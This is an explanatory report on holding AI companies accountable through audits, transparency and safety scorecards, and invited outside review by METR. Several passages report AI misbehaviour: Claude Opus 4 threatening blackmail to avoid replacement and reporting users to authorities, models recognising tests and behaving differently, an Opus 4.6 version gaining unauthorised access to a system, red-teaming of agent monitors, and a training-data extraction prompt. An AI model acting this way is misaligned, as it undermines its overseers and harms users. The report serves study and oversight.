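People may not want the police to have a product even if it is accurate. In her written testimony to Congress in May 2019, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini warned that authoritarian governments or personal enemies could abuse face analysis however well it worked. She asked for a moratorium on police adoption until regulation was in place. By then, AI researchers had signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers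 ask Amazon to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement*. Shareholders had made a similar request, citing Gender Shades, but Amazon kept selling it.

The change came in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of its product for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. San Francisco and several other cities had already banned their police from using it. Police elsewhere could still buy it from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

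The named companies reduced their error rates within about six months of the private notice, but it took two more years and a national protest movement to get three large suppliers out of police work. The audit contributed to the second change by giving campaigners, shareholders and senators solid evidence to cite. The companies had a commercial reason to fix their classifiers, since better ones are easier to sell, but no such reason to give up a class of customer.

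### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter's users carried out their own audit in September 2020. The site used an algorithm to decide which part of a large photo to show in the feed, and some users thought it preferred white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then checked which one the feed showed. Many people repeated the experiment, which required only a Twitter account.

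Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm for bias before launch and found none, but it agreed to look again. Its researchers reported in May 2021 that the algorithm departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. This bias was much milder than the most popular examples had suggested. Twitter nevertheless began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones, because it believed people should decide how to crop a picture.

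Unlike Amazon, Twitter then opened the algorithm to outsiders and ran a bias bounty, a competition with prizes for finding further faults (*Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The paper notes that outsiders seldom trust a company's internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Twitter let people check its audit by releasing the code.

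The case has no comparison group, but the order of events makes a coincidence unlikely. Twitter had tested its algorithm and was satisfied with it, and began the second analysis only after users complained. As with Meta's tagging feature, the company could solve the problem by removing something few people would miss.

### Do audits change language models?

The evidence here is much thinner. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that well-publicised audits have occasionally led to changes in models already in use. Their source for this is the face analysis retest, which was six years old by then and concerned a different kind of software.

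In February 2025 the BBC published a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then organised a larger study with 22 media organisations in 18 countries, published that October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In the BBC's share of the answers in that study, the figure had fallen to 37%.

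This looks like a smaller version of the improvement at IBM, but it is harder to interpret. Both rounds covered the same four assistants, so there was no comparison group like Amazon and Kairos. All four companies were also updating their models throughout the period for reasons unrelated to the BBC. The results differed even though the companies had received the same publicity. In the second round, about a third of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity had significant problems, against around half of Gemini's. The BBC may have helped, but a 14-point fall over a few months of rapid technical progress is not enough to show that it did.

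Language models are also hard to retest. A face classifier gives one of two answers, which a researcher can mark right or wrong. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, and journalists have to judge whether an omission is serious. The developer can also fix the answers to the specific questions in the audit, which would raise the score but barely improve the model's other answers.

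In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. In an early attempt at coordinated disclosure for chatbots, they told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests, but the researchers pointed out that blocking one prompt leaves the memorised text in the model, where another prompt might extract it.

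Chatbots also complicate private warnings. Gender Shades required only three emails, but a trick that works on one company's chatbot often works on others. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed letting researchers report a flaw in a standard form to every developer it might affect, with legal protection for good-faith testing.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied public naming for much longer in pollution and workplace safety. The most famous example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986 after the Bhopal disaster in India. It requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes each factory's figures. James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, the publicly traded companies he studied lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day.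 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell the most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade. But as with the evidence on Amazon, nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory began. The inventory also relies on companies to report honestly. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked the reports against government air monitors in 2006 and found that the monitors did not show the large falls in lead and nitric acid that companies had reported. Researchers who retest a product themselves don't have to rely on company reports.

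Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) has a much better comparison group. From 2009 the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. Employers just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, so Johnson could compare what happened at workplaces near each. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke far fewer safety rules. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

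Those neighbouring factories responded to someone else's bad publicity, which Amazon and Kairos apparently did not do in 2018. One likely reason is that a factory near the shamed one could expect an inspection too, while no agency was going to test Amazon's classifier. Johnson's results may therefore overstate what critics can achieve without a regulator's support.

How information reaches people also matters. In 1998, the United States began requiring water suppliers to publish annual quality reports, but only larger suppliers had to mail them to customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that in Massachusetts the mailing requirement cut larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%.

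### Which audits get results

The audits that worked best identified a specific fault that anyone could measure again. IBM had a number to improve, and the researchers could later check whether it had changed. The drawback, as with age guessing, is that a company may improve only the number being measured. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some test material private and changing the task between rounds.

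Naming several competitors together probably helps, because a company that does nothing will look worse once its rivals improve. Buolamwini and Raji favour this explanation, which fits Microsoft and Face++ releasing new versions a day apart, although that could be chance. The case is somewhat stronger for giving companies private notice with a firm publication date, since IBM acted so soon after the findings became public.

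Publishing an audit's results isn't enough if nobody with influence reads them. In an account of auditing that Kun describes, the last stage is "audit advocacy", when auditors take their findings to people who can bring about change. Gender Shades had coverage in a national newspaper, a video and eventually a congressional hearing. An audit that skips this stage can do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-matching software, warns that inadequate audits can lend credibility to systems that work badly.

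As in the four recent episodes, companies made the changes that were easy for them, such as retraining a classifier or dropping an automatic crop. An auditor can show how often a product makes mistakes, but the decision to stop selling it to the police involves revenue, politics and competitors who may take the contract. The evidence from face recognition suggests that critics need allies more powerful than a research team to get a company to stop those sales.

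## Do public scorecards make companies disclose more?

Anyone who bought the face analysis software could count its mistakes, but outside testing can't reveal what data a developer trained its chatbot on or which safety tests it ran before release. Outsiders depend on the company to tell them. According to a well-known argument in economics, companies should do so with little prompting. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, nearly every seller will disclose.

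### Silence as bad news

Suppose the safety of companies' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own model's level and can either publish test results that prove it or keep quiet, but it can't lie. Customers value a model at whatever level of safety they believe it has.

If every company kept quiet, customers would assume each one scored the average, 50. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing its score. Once those companies published, customers would assume the silent ones averaged 25, so the companies above 25 would gain by publishing too. That would lower the average of the rest to 12.5, and the process would continue until only a company at 0 had nothing to gain.

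Real disclosure has costs. A company pays for tests and lawyers, competitors may learn something, and a document may help someone who is suing. Call the cost c, in the same units as safety, and let t be the level at which a company doesn't mind whether it publishes or not. Companies below t stay silent. They are spread evenly between 0 and t, so customers assume that a silent company is at t/2. A company exactly at t gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't:

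t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 20, companies below 40 stay silent. A company at 40 that disclosed would be left with 20, the same value customers assume for a silent company.

The argument also needs customers who notice silence. Suppose half of them don't, and assume that any company they have heard nothing about is average, at 50. The other half still assume t/2. Staying silent is then worth the midpoint of 50 and t/2, which is 25 + t/4. With a cost of 20:

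t − 20 = 25 + t/4, so ¾t = 45 and t = 60.

Inattention has raised the share of silent companies from 40% to 60%. It would keep a third of them silent even if disclosure were free. People do seem to make this mistake. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players who received no report from a sender guessed a higher number than the hidden one usually was.

A scorecard should reduce inattention, because it puts a zero beside the name of a company whose missing document most people would never have noticed. If it cut the inattentive share from a half to a quarter, the threshold would fall from 60 to 52. If everyone paid attention, the threshold would fall only to 40, because disclosing would still cost 20. On this model, a scorecard should lead middling companies to disclose, but not the worst ones.

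One of the model's assumptions, that a company knows how safe its product is, fits AI badly. A developer can avoid an awkward result by not testing, so its silence may mean that the result was bad or that it never ran the test.

### A hundred questions for each company

The longest-running test of whether public scorecards increase disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three times. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that can support many products. The index has 100 indicators, each worth zero points or one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes 34 on the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and testing; and 36 on what happens after release. For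 example, one indicator covers how much data the company used, and another covers whether it has published a policy to protect whistleblowers.

Companies mostly earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows. A developer that publishes bad results from its risk tests gets the same point as one that publishes good results.

The researchers also talk to the companies. For the 2025 edition they contacted 23 developers, and seven wrote reports that answered the indicators one by one. The team compiled reports on another six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Many sent long emails or arranged calls. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores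 rose by 9.71 points. Few outsiders get to question AI companies in this much detail, and the exchange brings the index closer to what Bovens calls a forum than a published ranking alone would.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
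| December 2025 | 13 | Seven reports by companies, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a scorecard can produce disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, about six months later. Companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company from the first edition published something new. Several revealed how much computing power they had used in training, or explained how they enforced their rules for users. These facts first appeared in documents that the companies wrote for the index, so the index very likely prompted their disclosure.

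Some of the new information took little effort to disclose. Several companies earned points on the treatment of data workers by explaining that they hadn't used any. The researchers later decided that a few of their criteria had been too generous. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation".

Disclosure about preventing model theft is a more substantial example. Most large American developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models, but Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and the researchers credit the index with some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

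### How much did transparency fall in 2025?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average then dropped from 58 to about 41. The actual decline was smaller than the difference between these averages.

The researchers had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were altered, merged or split. Many had also become harder. For example, to get the point for capabilities, a company now had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to have.

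The group of companies had also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32, and several of the 2024 companies dropped out. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. So about 6 points of the 17-point headline drop came from lower scores at those nine companies, and the rest came from the change in which companies were included.

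Even those 6 points partly reflect how much effort went into the reporting. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025, and reports by companies scored about twice as high as reports by the researchers. Companies that don't write a report may be more secretive anyway, but researchers also miss published information, so a company can score zero for something it has disclosed. An AI agent that repeated the team's searches on the six companies found relevant information the researchers had overlooked on about 13 indicators per company.

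Individual companies' scores moved in opposite directions. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, a smaller firm that sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. A harder test can't explain all of the falls, because the researchers found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Mistral had previously let anyone download its flagship model, but the one scored in 2025 was closed, and the company got none of the 34 points for resources.

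To deal with the problem of the changing test, Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the same 24 indicators from 2025, all about the first and largest stage of training, to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked every one against the documents. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3, while Meta's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

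Islam and Zaman's study covers only models that people can download, which leaves out the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the releases they compare also differ in kind as well as in age. But the study didn't depend on companies filling in a form, and it still found more losses than gains. It also shows that a total score can stay the same while disclosure changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two models from a non-profit laboratory, both scored 17, although the newer one had gained three points and lost three others.

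The index team had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey, repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025. The team's next edition may well show companies disclosing more about training data, because European law now requires a public summary of it.

### Who stays silent

The companies' reasons for not disclosing resemble the cost c. Anthropic said on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive position. Google argued more specifically that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures on computing power could help rivals reconstruct its methods. The researchers suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data at all. The average company earned only 15% of the points for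 basic facts about its training data, such as size and languages.

Companies disclose more when the results are favourable. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how much its capability test questions overlapped with its training data. Buyers need to know this because a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is, but a company with high scores has an incentive not to check.

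Customers' attention also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. A bank that builds a product on someone else's AI model takes on some of the legal risk, so it asks about the training data, whereas someone planning a holiday with a chatbot probably doesn't. These two kinds of customer roughly match the attentive and inattentive halves of the audience in the model. The sample is small, though, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

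Stanford HAI instead concluded from the wide spread of scores that transparency depends mostly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. But incentives differ between companies. IBM's model is small and, by the company's own account, cost about $10 million to build. IBM also advertises trustworthiness to corporate buyers, and it gives away much less by being open than OpenAI or Google would. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

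The big American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these companies would dislike a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

A company can also avoid a low rank by not appearing in the ranking. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own work, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The researchers scored six of the companies that didn't write reports because they considered them too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined but don't appear in the ranking at all, so the scorecard didn't make their silence visible,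 which is how it was expected to increase disclosure.

### Grading safety as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades how responsibly companies develop AI, with disclosure as only one part. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey about matters that are hard to see from outside, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

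The table sets the results beside the 2025 transparency scores. "Existential safety" means a company's preparations for keeping very advanced AI under human control.

| Company | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes | 35 |
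| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D | Yes | 41 |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | F | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D | F | Yes | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F | No | 26 |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- | F | No | 32 |
| Mistral | F | not graded | D- | F | No | 18 |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. The economists' argument predicts this pattern if companies with little to boast about keep quiet. But the index's scoring method would produce some of the pattern anyway. One of its 37 indicators gives companies credit for engaging with the survey, and reviewers are likely to mark a company down when they find no evidence of a practice. The ranking therefore can't distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that merely don't answer surveys.

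The survey has made some information public, since the institute publishes the answers. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time in the previous edition. Five took part again in summer 2026, so participation hasn't grown, even though the index now covers one more company.

The grades' effect on company behavior is harder to determine. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators carried over from the winter edition, so comparing grades is safer here than with the transparency index. Four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same, and Meta's rose after it published a more detailed safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and these probably influenced the companies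 more than the non-profit's grades did. Over the same period, several companies weakened earlier safety pledges despite being graded.

### Comparing leaders with the rest

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that several large technology companies founded in 2016, takes a gentler approach. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote the report after reviewing over 150 published sources, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Pratt and Tanjaya assessed four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing users' feedback.

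The paper rated "practice leaders" as having made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the rest of the field as having made less on both. Rating companies in groups puts less pressure on a laggard than grading it by name, and an organisation with companies among its founders may prefer that.

Their overall finding matches the pattern in the transparency index. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for example, but not the prevalence of other misuse. Partnership on AI also warns that, under recent laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly share information privately. That could help the officials who receive it, but public scorecards can't use it.

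### Are the grades fair?

Critics can reasonably complain that scorecards reward paperwork. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the safety grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the grades as averaged expert assessments, not the results of an independent audit. The advice to DeepSeek and Mistral begins with publishing a full safety framework. A company could do that just by producing a well-written document, and Stelling and colleagues found that many existing frameworks commit their companies to very little.

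The safety index does consider more than companies' documents. It includes the results of standard safety tests that outsiders run on the models, and the latest edition added indicators on major incidents and military use. The reviewers also marked companies down when their conduct didn't match their documents. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy read reasonably well but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic ranked first but still drew criticism for "questionable military engagements".

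The complaint is misplaced for the transparency index, since the researchers only set out to measure disclosure. IBM's score of 95 reflects how much the company discloses and is not a safety rating. The researchers, who are all based in the United States, acknowledge that some indicators may be biased toward Western practices. For example, Chinese companies might coordinate with their government through channels that the questions don't capture.

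The safety index is more open to criticism over its weights. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's C+ or find out whether the seven reviewers agreed on it, whereas anyone can add up the points in the transparency index. The institute responds that it publishes the evidence, that reviewers justify their grades in writing, and that they judge companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other. A company can therefore dispute the facts but not the weighting. Using judgement does have an advantage, because simple addition would give a published system prompt the same value as a careful test of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Small gaps between scores, such as Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, are not meaningful.

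The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in the United States, and its website lists the index alongside such projects. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that advocates regulation. Poor grades help the case for new laws, so the institute has a motive to be harsh. More awkwardly, one indicator rewards companies for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building AI far beyond human ability until people can control it and the public supports it. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with its position.

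The institute describes the index as impartial. It says that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that the index is meant to counter this with "reputational pressure." The reviewers are unpaid volunteers, most of them academics. The disputed indicator can't matter much, because it is one of ten in its area and would make up about a sixtieth of the overall grade if reviewers weighted everything equally.

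The two scorecards rank the eight companies they share in a similar order. Both put Anthropic first, Google and OpenAI in the next two places, and Mistral and xAI in the bottom half. The main exception is DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight on transparency and seventh on safety. The similarity suggests that the campaigning hasn't distorted the ranking much, although the scorecards aren't fully independent because they draw on many of the same documents. The campaigning could still have affected how low the grades are, and there is no outside standard for deciding whether the best company deserves a C+ or a B.

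The people behind the safety index don't claim it is enough. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough" and that only binding standards for everyone could work. Sabina Nong, who led the work of collecting evidence, said she expected companies to take back more of their promises.

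### The penalty for candour

Disclosure can also hurt a company more than silence because of how people react. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. The card described a test that placed the model in a fictional company with access to its emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. In another test, the model reported people to the authorities for using it in ways it judged unethical.

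*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described the reaction, including headlines that the model would scheme and had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic received a lot of abuse on social media over the model's "ratting", and some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Much of the coverage left out that testers had built the scenario to force a choice between blackmail and being shut down. Anthropic had also released the model with stricter protections than any it had used before.

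Goldman worried that other companies would learn to say less. The disclosure model shows why they might. If headlines like these raise the cost of disclosure from 20 to 30, and half the audience still assumes that silent companies are average, then t − 30 = 25 + t/4, and the threshold rises from 60 to about 73. Nearly three-quarters of companies would keep quiet, including many that are safer than average.

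There isn't much evidence of such a chilling effect. The lapses Goldman mentions came before the backlash. Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. In May, OpenAI launched a public page of safety test results. Anthropic continued to publish long system cards, including the one in June 2026 that revealed its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 and drew criticism again. However, a chilling effect would be difficult to detect, because companies don't announce their decisions to leave something out.

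An Anthropic product manager, Michael Gerstenhaber, had told Goldman before the launch that openness was part of a "race to the top", in which one company's standards put pressure on the others. This pressure works only if people think less of companies that publish nothing. Nathan Lambert argued that system cards are really for people like him, a small minority who follow the technology closely. Such readers can recognise a frank test report as a good sign. But if only one company reports blackmail by its model, people who see only the headline may conclude that no other model is capable of it.

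In June 2025 Anthropic published the results of a blackmail test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Giving every model the same test removes most of the disadvantage of disclosing bad results, because companies that disclose nothing are compared too. Anthropic could test its rivals' models only because they were already on sale. An outsider needs the developer's permission to run such a test before release.

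## What can outside reviewers establish when the company controls access?

Developers increasingly let outsiders test unreleased models, read private documents and work in their offices. The developer chooses whom to invite and what to show them, and it can usually stop them from publishing some of what they learn. An invited reviewer can find out much more than someone with a customer account, but the public has to take more of the findings on trust.

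### What each kind of access is good for

| Access | What a reviewer can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the product | How often the version on sale makes a particular mistake | What the company knew, and what its unreleased models can do |
| Early use of an unreleased model | Whether the model can do certain dangerous tasks before the public gets it | The most it could do, and how the company uses it internally |
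| Private documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its published conclusion | Whether the evidence is complete |
| The model's reasoning and inner workings | Whether the model is hiding something that its answers don't reveal | Whether the company's safeguards would stop it |
| Staff, offices and internal systems | Whether safeguards work and the company follows its own policies | Anything missing from the company's records |

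The Gender Shades researchers needed only the first kind. Dangerous abilities are harder to measure than a classifier's mistakes. METR (2026), a non-profit that specialises in testing the most advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready to find the upper limit of the model's ability. It judged, partly from extra information Anthropic provided, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

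By September, METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on what Anthropic told it. METR (2026) lists the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but the company could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Reviewers on the premises can find problems that the company doesn't know about and that therefore don't appear in its documents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also involved someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

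How much deeper access helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could send and how much of a model it could see. For estimating whether a classifier favoured one of two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the classifier's internals. In another task, a developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to a different input as its real answer, and the auditor needed internal access to catch this. Detecting lies by chatbots also required some internal access, but deeper access added little.

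The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, so the exact results may not carry over to Claude or ChatGPT. But the results suggest that an audit like Gender Shades doesn't need access to trade secrets if the company allows enough queries, while a reviewer who suspects the company of cheating needs to look inside the system.

### Testing without an invitation

Uninvited testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Chatbot users must accept terms of service, which commonly forbid getting around safeguards, extracting hidden information or sending questions automatically. Safety testing can involve all three. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of stills from well-known films. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT until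 it repeated Times articles.

Researchers in the United States probably face less risk of prosecution than they used to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorised access. A federal court ruled in 2020 that it didn't, in a case brought by academics who study online discrimination. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice may not count as "security research", and a company can still sue for breach of contract. These risks might deter the pharmacist in the warfarin case from writing a program to send those 200 questions.

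In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for good-faith researchers. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Because a company might call any critic's work bad faith, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vet the researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that both developers and policymakers adopt targeted safe harbors. These would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and they should not leave a gap in legal liability when something goes wrong.

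A tester and a criminal may send a chatbot the same prompts, and the company has to decide on the spot whether to block them. Registering testers in advance would help, but it would leave out ordinary users like the ones who exposed Twitter's cropping algorithm. A safe harbor would protect only the testing that people can already do from outside. Outside reviewers would still need an invitation to see private documents or unreleased models.

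### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic and METR have published an unusually full record of what happens when a company invites outside review. Their exchange over risk reports began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report alongside METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the review, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. A reviewer who has both drafts can judge whether the redactions make the risk look smaller.

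The next report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disputed how much Anthropic's own tests could show about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected that there was more.

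METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was weaker reassurance than it seemed, because neither METR nor Anthropic knew about an earlier incident when METR wrote its review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test. This happened before the model's release, so METR's statement was accurate. Anthropic found the case through a set of transcripts that its earlier search for security incidents had missed, which it came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Outside review can therefore also help because a company preparing its records for someone else may find things it has overlooked.

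Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in early March. For the revised version, METR (2026) had answers to about two dozen questions and judged the redactions against four criteria. METR then published separate reviews of the two versions and advised people to read the first review, because it covered the original report. Without a review of the original, a company could correct its report before publication and leave readers with a review that had little to criticise.

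METR's criticism was harsher in May, when it reviewed one section of a broader risk report from February. In that section, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

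METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic again prepared changes. METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered the changes METR expected to see in the public report, but METR still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

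Anthropic's next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, an objection METR raised in March. METR may have influenced the new rating, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable, and the company had just disclosed several security incidents.

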